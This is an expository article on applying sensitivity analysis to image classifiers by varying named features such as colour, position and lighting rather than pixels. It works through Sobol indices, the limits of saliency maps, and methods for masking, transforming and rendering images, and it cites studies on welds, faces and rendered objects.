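# Sensitivity analysis of neural networks to meaningful image features instead of pixels

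## Sensitivity analysis, and what counts as a meaningful feature

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output changes when its inputs change. Engineers and scientists developed it for computer models of rivers, reactors, markets and the like, and researchers now apply it to neural networks, including those that classify images. An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, the pixel values, and returns a label such as "truck" or "good weld". The pixel values are its literal inputs, but people who build or buy a classifier tend to want to know whether the label would change if the truck were blue, stood further to the left, or were in worse light. To find out, an analyst has to turn colour, position and lighting into inputs and vary those instead of the pixels.

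### A classifier and its output

A network $f$ that takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, receives 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. It computes one score, called a logit, for each class, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A sensitivity analysis tracks a single output, so the analyst picks the logit or the probability of one class, usually the image's true class.

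The logit and the probability can give different impressions of the same effect. In a classifier with two classes, where one logit is enough, the formula $\text{logit} = \log(P/(1-P))$ links the logit to the probability $P$. Suppose that repainting a truck lowers its logit from 6 to 3. The probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, because near 1 it changes little even when the logit changes a lot. An analyst could therefore correctly report either a large effect of colour on the logit or a small effect on the probability.

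### Models whose inputs already had names

Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, trace sensitivity analysis back to the design of experiments, a set of statistical techniques developed in the early twentieth century to learn the most from costly, noisy trials in fields and laboratories. As computers spread in the 1970s and 80s, modellers applied these ideas to simulations, where a second run with the same inputs gives exactly the same output. The inputs of such a simulation are named quantities with units, such as the pressure in a vessel or the dose of a drug. If an analysis attributes 70% of the uncertainty in the output to the dose, the reader knows to measure the dose more carefully.

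Machine learning developed largely apart from this work. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that most methods for explaining a trained model are forms of sensitivity analysis under other names, and that the machine learning community has sometimes reinvented methods from other fields. One of their examples is the partial dependence plot, which plots the average prediction against one input and is based on a decomposition of functions that dates back to 1948. Saliency maps, which show how strongly a prediction responds to the colour values of each pixel, are also a form of sensitivity analysis.

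If Scholbeck and colleagues are right, an analyst of image classifiers can borrow most of the mathematics from sensitivity analysis. They also recommend defining importance before choosing a method, as sensitivity analysts do. In machine learning, the choice of method often determines what importance means, and scores from different methods often cannot be compared. Other fields cannot supply names for the image features, however, because a pixel value, unlike a dose, has no meaning of its own.

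### Local and global analysis

Local sensitivity analysis measures the effect of small changes around one input. Its simplest form is a derivative, the change in output per unit change in one input with the others held fixed. Global sensitivity analysis measures the effects of inputs as they all vary over stated ranges.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, give two reasons why a derivative can mislead. When the model is nonlinear, the derivative depends on where in an input's range it is taken. When inputs interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, the derivative also depends on the values of the other inputs. For example, suppose a model's output is $c \times p$, with both inputs running from −1 to 1. At the centre, where both are 0, changing either one alone leaves the output at 0, so a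 local analysis there finds no sensitivity to either input. But when both inputs move to the corners of the range, the output is −1 or 1.

Changing one input at a time from a fixed centre misses most of the input space when there are many inputs, even with larger steps. The points all lie within a sphere that just fits inside the cube of possible settings. This sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten. Even so, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers in their review, which covered 19 subject areas, failed to explore the input space properly.

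Local analysis is still useful when a network gets one photograph wrong and an engineer wants to know what change would have corrected the result, because the right place to look is among images close to that photograph. It is a poor basis for general claims about the network, because neural networks are nonlinear.

### Semantic features and the function that draws them

A semantic feature is a property of an input that a person can name and change, such as an object's colour, position or texture. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu et al., 2026), a framework for testing vision networks, defines them similarly, as attributes of a scene that people can interpret, and includes an operator that alters a chosen feature in an image. One test uses the rule that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The researchers took road scenes in which the driving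 system obeyed this rule and used an image generator to change the colour of the vehicle ahead. Some of the altered scenes made the system break the rule, and changes to blue, green and teal did so consistently.

In that case colour is a spurious feature, meaning that it affects the prediction but is irrelevant to the right answer. Colour would be a legitimate feature for a traffic light classifier.

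To measure such effects, rather than collect failures, the analyst needs numbers for the features. Let $s$ be a list of settings, say a hue, a horizontal position and a lamp brightness. A feature-to-image function $T$ turns the settings into a picture, and the network turns the picture into a score. The object of study is the two together:

$$h(s) = f(T(s))$$

The function $h$ has three named inputs, whereas $f$ has 150,528. All the sensitivity analysis methods that modellers developed for inputs such as pressure and dose apply to $h$ unchanged. The network's reliance on a feature is how much the output changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. For example, if the truck's colour changes from $c_1$ to $c_2$ while its position $p$ stays fixed, the reliance on colour is the difference between $h(c_2, p)$ and $h(c_1, p)$. This assumes that $T$ changes only the intended feature.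 If repainting the truck also softens its edges, the measured reliance on colour will include the effect of the softer edges.

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, ran an analysis of exactly this form. They used $T$ to change the brightness, rotation and tilt of one photograph of a weld, which they gave to a network that sorts welds into six types. They drew 1,000 combinations of settings, ran the network on the resulting images and fitted a surrogate model, a formula fast enough to analyse in the network's place. They first converted the network's probabilities to logits, because the formula's output is not limited to the range between 0 and 1. On their own, tilt accounted for 37% of the variance of the logit, brightness for 17% and rotation for 11%. The remaining 35% came from the features acting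 jointly, which changing one feature at a time from a single starting point would have missed.

$T$ can also be a physical setup. For a second classifier, which BMW uses to check the emblems on its cars, the same researchers set up a camera, an adjustable lamp and an angle scale, and photographed 100 combinations of rotation and brightness. Here the joint effect of rotation and brightness had the largest share, at 40%.

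Using named features instead of pixels also makes the analysis computationally feasible. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, ran a global analysis on a small network for diabetes data but judged it inapplicable to two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, where they used local analysis of pixels instead. However, Bahr and colleagues adapted ResNet-18 for their welds, and Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, studied the same network by varying a few high-level controls over the image and measuring how activity inside the network responded. The obstacle therefore seems to be the number of inputs more than the size of the network. A standard sampling scheme that Razavi and colleagues describe needs $N(K+2)$ runs for $K$ inputs, where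 $N$ is the number of base samples. With $N = 1{,}000$, it needs 5,000 runs for three features and about 150 million for 150,528 pixel values.

### Location, reliance and accuracy

People who ask what a classifier "uses" may have any of three questions in mind:

- Where in the image does the evidence lie?
- Which property does the prediction depend on?
- Does accuracy fall when that property is gone?

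A saliency map shows where in an image the network is sensitive. For the blue truck, it may well highlight the truck, and it would do so whether the network responded to the paint, the outline or the size. To separate these, we have to change the paint and keep the outline the same, which measures how much the network relies on the paint.

An analyst can measure a network's reliance on a feature with unlabelled images, because only the change in output matters, but needs labels to measure the feature's effect on accuracy. To learn whether colour is needed for accuracy, one might turn a labelled test set grey and count the extra mistakes. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems, makes the same distinction between sensitivity analysis, which perturbs an input and records the effect on the output, and an ablation study, which removes the input and judges its importance by predictiveness.

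A feature's effect on the output and its importance for accuracy can disagree in either direction. When the truck was repainted, its logit fell from 6 to 3, but the classifier still labelled it a truck, so a large effect did not reduce accuracy. If the logit had instead dropped from 0.2 to −0.2, a far smaller effect would have changed the label. Redundancy complicates the comparison further, because a network may respond to both colour and outline but still classify well enough by outline when the colour is gone. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies several importance measures to networks for a problem in topology, also warns that a feature with high local sensitivity need not be critical for accuracy across the data.

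### Results depend on the ranges

Take a network and a feature-to-image function that together give

$$h = 2c + p$$

where colour $c$ and position $p$ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A uniform variable on the range from $-a$ to $a$ has variance $a^2/3$. Position therefore contributes a variance of 1/3. Colour contributes 4/3, because doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four. The total is 5/3, of which colour accounts for 80% and position for 20%.

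If position instead ranges from −2 to 2 and nothing else changes, its contribution to the output variance rises to 4/3, the same as colour's, and each feature accounts for 50%. The network itself is unchanged, since a unit step in colour still moves the output by 2 and a unit step in position still moves it by 1. Which feature dominates therefore depends on the features' ranges as well as on the network.

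The shape of the distribution affects the result, as does its width. If colour takes only its two extreme values, each half the time, while position keeps its original range, colour's share rises to 92%. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that such shifts can reverse a ranking. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) develops a way to measure how much results change when the distributions are uncertain.

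Every global result therefore depends on both the network and the chosen ranges. In the weld study, Bahr and colleagues let tilt vary by 20 degrees either way, rotation by 30, and brightness by a factor between 0 and 2, where 0 makes the picture black. If they had limited brightness to the flicker of a factory lamp, its 17% share would probably have been smaller and tilt's share even larger. No range is correct in itself, but the easiest to defend is usually one based on a record of the conditions in which the classifier will work.

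### The steps of an analysis

1. Fix the question. Decide which output to follow, and whether the aim is to find the features that matter most or to rule out those that hardly matter. Razavi and colleagues complain that in practice the available method often dictates the purpose.

2. Choose the features and build $T$. Then look at a good number of the pictures it makes, to see whether each setting changes its own feature and nothing else.

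3. Set a range and a distribution for each feature. Some combinations of settings may never occur in real data, and Scholbeck and colleagues caution that predictions there are extrapolations, which reflect nothing the network learned from examples.

4. Sample the settings, varying all the features together, and record the network's output for each picture. If there are many features, common practice is to screen them with a cheap technique such as the Morris method, which averages the effects of single steps from many starting points, and to keep only the influential ones.

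5. Compute the indices. The usual choice is Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the features and their interactions.

6. Check the result. Resample the data to see how much the indices wobble, add runs until they settle, and try other plausible ranges. If a surrogate model stands in for the network, compare its output with the network's: Bahr and colleagues report a relative error of 0.057 for the welds but 0.23 for the emblems, so the emblem figures deserve less trust. Repeat the analysis on other images as well. The weld percentages come from a single photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether they hold for the rest of the data.

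## Why changing single pixels misses colour, position and texture

Many researchers run sensitivity analysis directly on pixels, but they learn little about colour, position or texture this way, for four reasons. A feature changes many pixels together, so its effect depends on how their separate effects add up. Several features occupy the same pixels. Global methods usually vary the pixels independently, which produces noise instead of pictures. Images also have so many pixels that these methods require a lot of computation. This last reason is weaker, because enough computing power removes the problem. Pixel analysis also sometimes finds things that nobody would have put on a list of features.

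### How pixel effects add up

Let $s$ be a single setting, say the brightness of a truck's paint, and let $T_i(s)$ be the value that the feature-to-image function gives to pixel $i$. If $s$ changes slightly and the other settings stay fixed, the chain rule of calculus gives the effect on the output:

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dT_i}{ds}$$

The factor $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to pixel $i$. The factor $dT_i/ds$ is how much that pixel changes per unit change in the setting. A gradient-based saliency map contains only the gradients.

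Suppose the paint covers 100 pixels, and network A has a gradient of 0.01 at each of them. Brightening all the pixels by 0.1 changes the output by 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1. Brightening one pixel by the same amount changes it by only 0.001, which an analyst could easily dismiss. Network B has gradients of 0.01 at half of the pixels and −0.01 at the other half, so the effects cancel and brightening the paint does not change the output.

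Network B may still respond to texture. If its gradients alternate between positive and negative from one column of pixels to the next, faint stripes that brighten the positive columns by 0.1 and darken the negative ones by 0.1 change its output by 0.1. The same stripes have no effect on network A.

| | Effect of brighter paint | Effect of stripes | Size of gradient at each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
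| Network A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Network B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A map of gradient sizes is therefore identical for a network that responds only to brightness and one that responds only to stripes. Many saliency maps discard the gradient's sign. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives a common definition of a pixel's sensitivity as the square of its gradient, so every pixel in the example scores 0.0001 and the whole truck scores 0.01 for both networks.

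Moving an object changes the pixels in yet another pattern. If a plain blue panel shifts one pixel to the right, the pixels in its middle stay blue. Only a thin strip along each side changes, from background to blue on the right and from blue to background on the left. The effect of the move depends on the gradients in those two strips, so a large gradient in the middle of the panel doesn't affect it.

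Small effects at many pixels add up in real networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the vulnerability of common networks to tiny changes across the whole input grows with the square root of the number of input values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so the vulnerability would be 7 times as large. This result applies to an attacker who uses the gradient to choose the direction of change at every pixel. Repainting a truck changes the pixels in a fixed pattern, so for small changes of the same size, its effect can be anywhere from zero to the attacker's.

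Pixel gradients are still useful if the analyst has already named the feature and built $T$. The chain rule then combines $T$ with the gradients, signs included, to give the effect of a small change in the feature. This formula fails for large changes, such as from red paint to blue, because the gradients change along the way. For those, it is simpler to make both pictures and run the network on each.

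### Where the evidence is and what it is

A saliency map that highlights the blue truck doesn't show whether the model responded to its colour or its outline. Maps of birds have the same problem. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes how heatmaps for a bird species classifier look almost identical across species, usually marking the head or upper body.

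*MorphoSHAP* (2026) starts from the same criticism and attributes the prediction to shapes instead of pixels. It labels each shape with a size and a geometric category, such as "elongated", and reports whether the shape counted for or against the prediction. This answers some questions about shape, but the labels do not cover colour.

Heatmaps can draw people's attention away from colour. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, outlines, tails and bellies much more often as reasons for a classification, while those without maps more often mentioned colour and background. According to the study, this is because colour and contrast are general properties of an image, which a map cannot assign to individual pixels.

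Saliency maps can fail to show people which feature matters to a network even when the features lie in different places, which should make the task easier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people looked at images with their saliency maps and judged whether the pictured object or a caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. They were also about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment tested only two types of map.

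Some image properties have no location. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a network to tell genuine photographs in online shop reviews from AI-generated ones. It scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so most of the network's apparent skill came from detecting the file format. Compression leaves traces over the whole frame, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to mark. The researchers found the problem by changing that one feature.

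Kuturin and colleagues also tested 17 kinds of map on a repaired detector. They deleted the region each map highlighted and checked whether the detector's score changed more than after a random deletion. Twelve kinds passed on photographs with a local edit, but only eight passed on wholly generated images. This fits the idea that maps work better when the evidence is in one place, though the researchers caution that passing this test does not make a map a faithful explanation.

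Making a separate map for each colour channel does not solve the problem either. Miao and Matveev changed one pixel in one channel at a time in small photographs of aeroplanes, and measured how each of VGG-16's five blocks of layers responded. The maps for red, green and blue differed in the first block, so the researchers concluded that this block is sensitive to colour. In the fourth block the maps looked alike, which they took as a sign that the network was by then responding to shape and texture instead.

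Differences between the sensitivity maps for the red, green and blue channels are weak evidence that a network relies on colour. Suppose a network first converts every image to grey by adding 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. It is about five times as sensitive to green as to blue, but a change of colour that leaves the grey value the same has no effect on its output. Miao and Matveev write that they cannot draw many firm conclusions from the maps.

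### Independent pixels produce noise

Global analysis is not limited to small changes, but the standard methods assume that the inputs vary independently. That may be reasonable for a simulation whose inputs are pressure and temperature. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, however, usually have similar values because they tend to show the same surface. Drawing each pixel value independently at random produces an image that looks like television static.

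Such draws also barely change the features that people ask about, such as brightness, even though each pixel varies over its full range. Suppose each of the 784 values in a 28 by 28 grey image is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One value has a standard deviation of 0.29, but the average over the image has a standard deviation of $0.29/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.01. Nearly all of the sampled images therefore have an average brightness between 0.48 and 0.52, and hardly any in a million fall outside 0.45 to 0.55.

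Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, had to treat pixels as independent when they analysed a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images. They tried 13 ways of sampling pixel values, including random black and white, random grey, and values taken from the same position in real images of one digit. The last of these comes closest to real data, but it still breaks up the pen strokes because it samples each pixel independently of its neighbours. They note that real images occupy only a very small part of the space of possible pixel values, and that a way to avoid the independence assumption would be valuable.

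They wanted to know how strongly the pixels interact. Their measure, the mean dimension, starts by splitting the variance of the output into parts that belong to single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. It is the average size of these groups, weighted by their shares of the variance:

$$\nu = \sum_u |u|\,\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $u$ is a group of inputs, $|u|$ is the number of inputs in it, $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance the group explains beyond what its smaller subgroups explain, and $\sigma^2$ is the total variance. If the inputs never interact, the mean dimension is 1. In the weld study by Bahr and colleagues, single features accounted for 65% of the variance and joint effects for 35%. If all the joint effects came from pairs, the mean dimension would be 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.35.

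The 784 pixels form more than $10^{236}$ groups, but computing the mean dimension requires only one total Sobol index per pixel, because it also equals the sum of these indices. Hoyt and Owen found mean dimensions from 1.35 to 1.92 for the logits under all 13 ways of sampling pixel values, while most values for the probabilities lay between about 3 and 20. An analyst will find more interaction in a network's probabilities than in its logits because converting logits to probabilities begins by exponentiating them. This turns sums into products, which can have strong interactions.

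Hoyt and Owen find it reassuring that 13 distributions agree, but the pixels are independent in every one of them. The low values for the logits therefore don't show whether pixels also act nearly alone in connected strokes, or whether adding up their separate effects is safe there for large changes. Two of the estimates for probabilities, 936 and 4,109, are impossible because the mean dimension of a function of 784 inputs cannot exceed 784. In both cases the probability of the digit 1 hardly varied under random noise, and the formula divides by that variance.

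In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) applied principal component analysis to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to vary the images more realistically. The method represents each photograph as a weighted sum of fixed patterns spread over the frame. The weights are uncorrelated across the collection, though not fully independent. The researchers then placed a layer that turns these weights back into pixels in front of the trained network, and varied the weights one at a time.

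Hahn and colleagues found a mean dimension of 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small early network. The much deeper DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 had mean dimensions of 5.55 and 7.91. Among versions of ResNet, the mean dimension rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to about 8 with 101, then levelled off. These results are not directly comparable with those for the digits, because Hahn and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the true class's probability, but the figures still suggest that interactions matter a good deal in deep image networks.

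The added layer is a feature-to-image function, and it removes much of the problem of independence. But its settings are weights of abstract patterns that usually have no everyday name. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) uses independent binary inputs instead of realistic ones, because the real distribution is highly structured and not fully known. That may be a sensible way to study how networks learn, but an engineer cannot use it to find out whether a classifier depends on paint colour.

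### The cost of varying every pixel

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With 1,000 base samples, analysing each value as a separate input takes 3,074,000 runs of the network, compared with 5,000 runs for three named features. These counts follow from the formula $N(K+2)$ for $N$ base samples and $K$ inputs, which a later section derives.

Three million runs are feasible for a small network. Hoyt and Owen used up to 2 million samples for 784 pixels, which by their formula comes to about 1.6 billion runs. The obstacle that made Miao and Matveev fall back on local analysis is therefore a limit that eases as computing power grows. The usefulness of the results matters more than the number of runs.

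Sensitivity analysis can be very useful when each input is a named quantity, as in Miao and Matveev's diabetes network, which took eight clinical variables. They increased the sample size from 128 to 65,536, until the Sobol indices stabilised. Glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest. When they retrained the network on only those three variables and insulin, its accuracy on test patients was about 80%, compared with 82.5% for all eight variables and about 69% for the other four. A clinic could use that result to decide which measurements to take.

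Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, compared six methods on a digit classifier by varying its 784 input pixels. They ranked the pixels with each method, then tested classification using only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones. The Morris method and the total Sobol index best separated useful pixels from useless ones. With 84 pixels, accuracy was below 80% for the top-ranked and below 60% for the bottom-ranked. With 684 pixels, the choice of method made almost no difference.

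The comparison provides useful information about the methods but little about digits. The better methods marked the centre of the image as important, which Sadeghi and Matwin had expected because MNIST digits are centred. This doesn't show whether the classifier depends on the slant of the digit or the thickness of its strokes. Hahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, where pixels near the border mattered least and those in the middle most. A pixel in the middle may show a wing in one photograph and fur in the next, so an average over many photographs mostly reflects where photographers place their subjects.

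SensX, the method of Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, avoids this averaging by analysing one image at a time, and it is cheap enough for images of normal size. It adapts the Morris method as follows:

1. Start from the image and draw a random target value for every pixel value, within a range that the method has calibrated for that image.
2. Replace the pixel values one at a time, in random order, until the whole image consists of target values.
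3. At each step, record the size of the change in the output per unit change in the pixel value.
4. Repeat with new targets and new orders, and average the results for each pixel value.

*Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2025), an earlier version of the work, applied this to all 150,528 values of a face photograph. SHAP, a widely used alternative, would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory. One walk took up to 7 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. At 7 minutes each, 1,000 walks would take almost five days for a single photograph. The same processor could do the 5,000 runs for three features in about 14 seconds, not counting the time to make the pictures.

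SensX still has the other difficulties. Its draws are independent, so the image is largely noise by the later steps of each walk. Aggarwal and colleagues defend this by saying that they want to discover which relations between inputs the network has learned, so they should not assume any beforehand. SensX also averages the sizes of the changes without their signs, so it would give networks A and B the same map.

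### What pixel maps can find

Pixel methods are useful because they locate evidence and don't require a list of features. Sometimes location is enough to answer the question. Montavon and colleagues mention a study that estimated how much a network depends on an object versus its surroundings by adding up the pixel scores inside the box around the object and comparing them with the scores outside it. Analysts can also treat whole regions as inputs and compute Sobol indices for them.

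SensX gave sensible locations for two vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches before processing it. The important pixels lay around the mouth for the smile detector, and around the frame and the bridge of the nose for the eyeglasses detector. In one photograph, perturbing the top 1,514 values, about 1% of the total, was enough to bring the confidence in a smile below 50%. The same test for eyeglasses required 38,579 values.

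The maps also showed an unexpected faint grid across the faces. Sensitivity was higher at the edges and centres of squares that matched the network's 16-by-16-pixel patches. Aggarwal and colleagues interpret the grid as a possible bias in the architecture. An analyst who varied only colour, position, lighting and expression would not have found it, because none of these describes where a pixel falls within a patch. In a separate system for analysing tissue samples, SensX revealed a similar dependence on grid artefacts from image preparation.

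So pixel maps can reveal a feature that nobody had named. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these maps do so reliably. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added a spurious feature: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on this feature, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the feature. They called a network spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

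When the researchers knew which feature had been planted and used images that contained it, the maps highlighted tags and stripes but worked less well for blur. When the images lacked the planted feature, as they might for an engineer who didn't know it existed, the maps did not reliably distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones. The maps also gave false alarms, indicating that normal networks depended on the feature.

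A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. Without a hint about possible spurious features, none of the explanations helped people detect the fault. With a hint, only concept activation helped, and only for visible features. This method measures a network's response to a concept that the user defines in advance.

These results weaken the case for using pixel maps to find features nobody thought to test, but they do not show that testing named features would have worked better. A feature-to-image function with no setting for hospital tags also cannot reveal that a network relies on them. The two kinds of analysis are best used together, with maps used to find candidate features and changes to the image used to test them. For the grid in the face photographs, an analyst could shift the picture by a few pixels, so that the mouth falls differently across the patches, and check whether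 the network's confidence in a smile changes.

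## How to change one feature of an image

To measure how much a network relies on a feature, an analyst has to change that feature and leave the rest of the image alone. The simplest approach is to divide the pixels into a few regions, such as the truck, the road and the sky, and change each region as a unit. This division, called an input partition, can separate an object from its background because they occupy different pixels, but it can't separate the truck's colour from its shape. The same pixels show both, even in smaller regions, so blacking them out removes both. To change only the colour, the analyst has to describe the image in other terms, such as an outline, a paint colour and a position, and make a new image from the altered description.

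A partition is also a simple feature-to-image function, with one on/off setting per region. If pixel $i$ lies in region $j$, then

$$T_i(m) = m_j\,x_i + (1-m_j)\,b_i$$

where $x_i$ is the original value of the pixel, $b_i$ is its replacement, and $m_j$ is 1 to keep the region or 0 to remove it. The analyst has to choose both the regions and the replacement, and a poor choice of either can spoil the result.

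### Removing a region

If the question is about a named object, the regions should follow its outline, which a person or a segmentation program can trace. Without a list of objects, analysts often use superpixels, small regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) divided images this way and trained a classifier to work from as few regions as possible.

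Three masks illustrate the advantage of hiding regions. Each hides 80% of the same picture, and all three lead to similar predictive performance. The first hides single pixels in an even pattern, but the picture remains readable through the gaps, so the analyst cannot tell which parts the classifier depends on. The second only dims the pixels, which may hide them from a person but barely affects a network. The third removes whole regions and leaves a recognisable set of parts.

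Ten regions can be kept or removed in only 1,024 ways, so an analyst can run the network on every combination. Later sections describe how to rank the regions in fewer runs with methods such as MoSIP, and how to compute their Sobol indices.

The replacement is harder to get right. Black and grey are common choices, but few training photographs have black or grey holes in them. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi mention that a ResNet becomes more likely to label a photograph a maze or a crossword when random small squares of it are missing.

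In one test on a ResNet-50, researchers removed more and more squares from images and averaged the accuracy from the intact image to the empty one. With black squares, the average was 18% when they removed squares in random order and 34% when they removed the most important ones first. Random removal did more damage even though it left the important parts in place for longer. The important squares lie close together, so removing them first leaves a large hole, while random removal leaves scattered holes that look like a puzzle. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the pattern of the holes rather than the model's reliance on the missing content.

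Blurring a region or adding noise to it disturbs the network less but leaves some of the content in place, so the network may still depend on the region even if the output hardly changes. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a removed region with plausible content, but if the region covered a dog's snout, the most plausible content is another snout.

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking for convolutional networks, whose layers compute weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of values. At each layer, the method fills a thin strip along the edge of the removed region with averages of the nearest visible values, runs the layer, and tells the next layer which values to ignore. Average accuracy on images with randomly removed squares rose to 58%. Vision transformers allow a simpler method, in which the analyst leaves out some of the image patches.

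The outline of a masked area can also reveal what was in it. To test for this, Balasubramanian and Feizi measured accuracy with the main object masked, then cut the same mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy should be much lower with the object-shaped mask, because it hides the whole object. For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference in accuracy was much smaller with black or grey masks than with layer masking, which suggests that the network still recognised the silhouette. The colour of the mask can also affect the prediction. With black masks, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

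Another approach is to name image regions without removing any. Soilis (2020), in *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, asked people to describe the areas that saliency maps highlighted, then looked for descriptions associated with each predicted class. This could show that a classifier's "female" predictions are associated with long hair, but not whether changing the hair would change the prediction.

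### Transforming the pixels directly

A formula is enough to change some features. To change the brightness of a photograph, as Bahr and colleagues did with their weld, the analyst multiplies every pixel value by a factor. The main side effect is lost detail in the brightest areas. With a factor of 1.5, pixels of 0.8 and 0.9 would both exceed the maximum of 1, so both become 1 and the difference between them disappears. The measured effect of brightness then includes the effect of the lost detail.

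Changing an image's hue can also change its brightness. Image software often changes hue by rotating colours around a wheel, and half a turn changes pure yellow into pure blue. With the weights for grey from the previous section (30% red, 59% green and 11% blue), the yellow has a grey value of 0.89 and the blue only 0.11. A network that converts every image to grey would therefore wrongly appear to rely heavily on hue. Colour spaces such as CIELAB store lightness separately and avoid most of this error, although a screen can only show a blue as light as pure yellow by making it paler.

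These formulas apply to the whole frame. To repaint only the truck, the analyst combines one with a region:

$$T(\theta) = m \odot H_\theta(x) + (1-m)\odot x$$

Here $H_\theta$ rotates the hue by an angle $\theta$, the mask $m$ is 1 on the truck's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask needs to exclude the windows and tyres, or they will change colour too.

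Rotating a square photograph by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of the frame empty at the corners, so the analyst again has to choose what to fill them with. Cropping to the largest upright square without empty corners avoids that choice, but restoring the original image size then enlarges everything by 37%. Applying the same crop to every image, including the unrotated one, keeps the size constant while the angle changes.

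Shifting a photograph sideways moves the background along with the object. To move the object alone, the analyst has to cut it out, paste it elsewhere and fill the hole it leaves.

Blur and patch shuffling are rough ways to separate texture from shape. Blur removes fine texture but also softens outlines. Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid, say four by four, and rearranges the squares. This keeps the texture within each square and breaks up the overall outline, but it also adds straight seams that ordinary photographs don't contain. If the network's output drops after shuffling, the cause could be either the lost outline or the seams.

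Direct transformations start from real photographs, need no training and take very little computing time. But a photograph doesn't contain a model of the scene, so if an analyst moves a truck to the left, its shadow and reflections won't adjust unless the analyst redraws them. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) notes that even careful edits of finished images tend to leave artefacts, and recommends changing the scene before rendering the image.

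### Rendering the scene

A renderer computes an image from three-dimensional models of objects, a set of lights and a camera. The user can set position, pose, size and lighting exactly, and the renderer computes the shadows from these settings. In Leclerc and colleagues' tool, the user supplies the models and surroundings, lists the settings to vary and their ranges, and picks a rule for choosing combinations of values. The tool renders an image for each combination, runs the network on it and logs the result.

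The researchers tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. They used 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes and varied several settings together, which revealed interactions between the settings. For example, the network usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not at that zoom in one well-lit mountain landscape. In another test, they gave objects the skins of animals such as zebras and crocodiles. Accuracy on previously correct images fell by 90 to 95%, and the new predictions usually matched the skin more than the object.

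In a third test, Leclerc and colleagues coloured the surface of a coffee mug by how accurate the network was when each part was visible, and found that accuracy fell when the inside showed. They guessed that the network had learned to expect coffee, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain some. To test this, they added a setting that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of viewpoints, and the network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. The whole test took one researcher less than a day.

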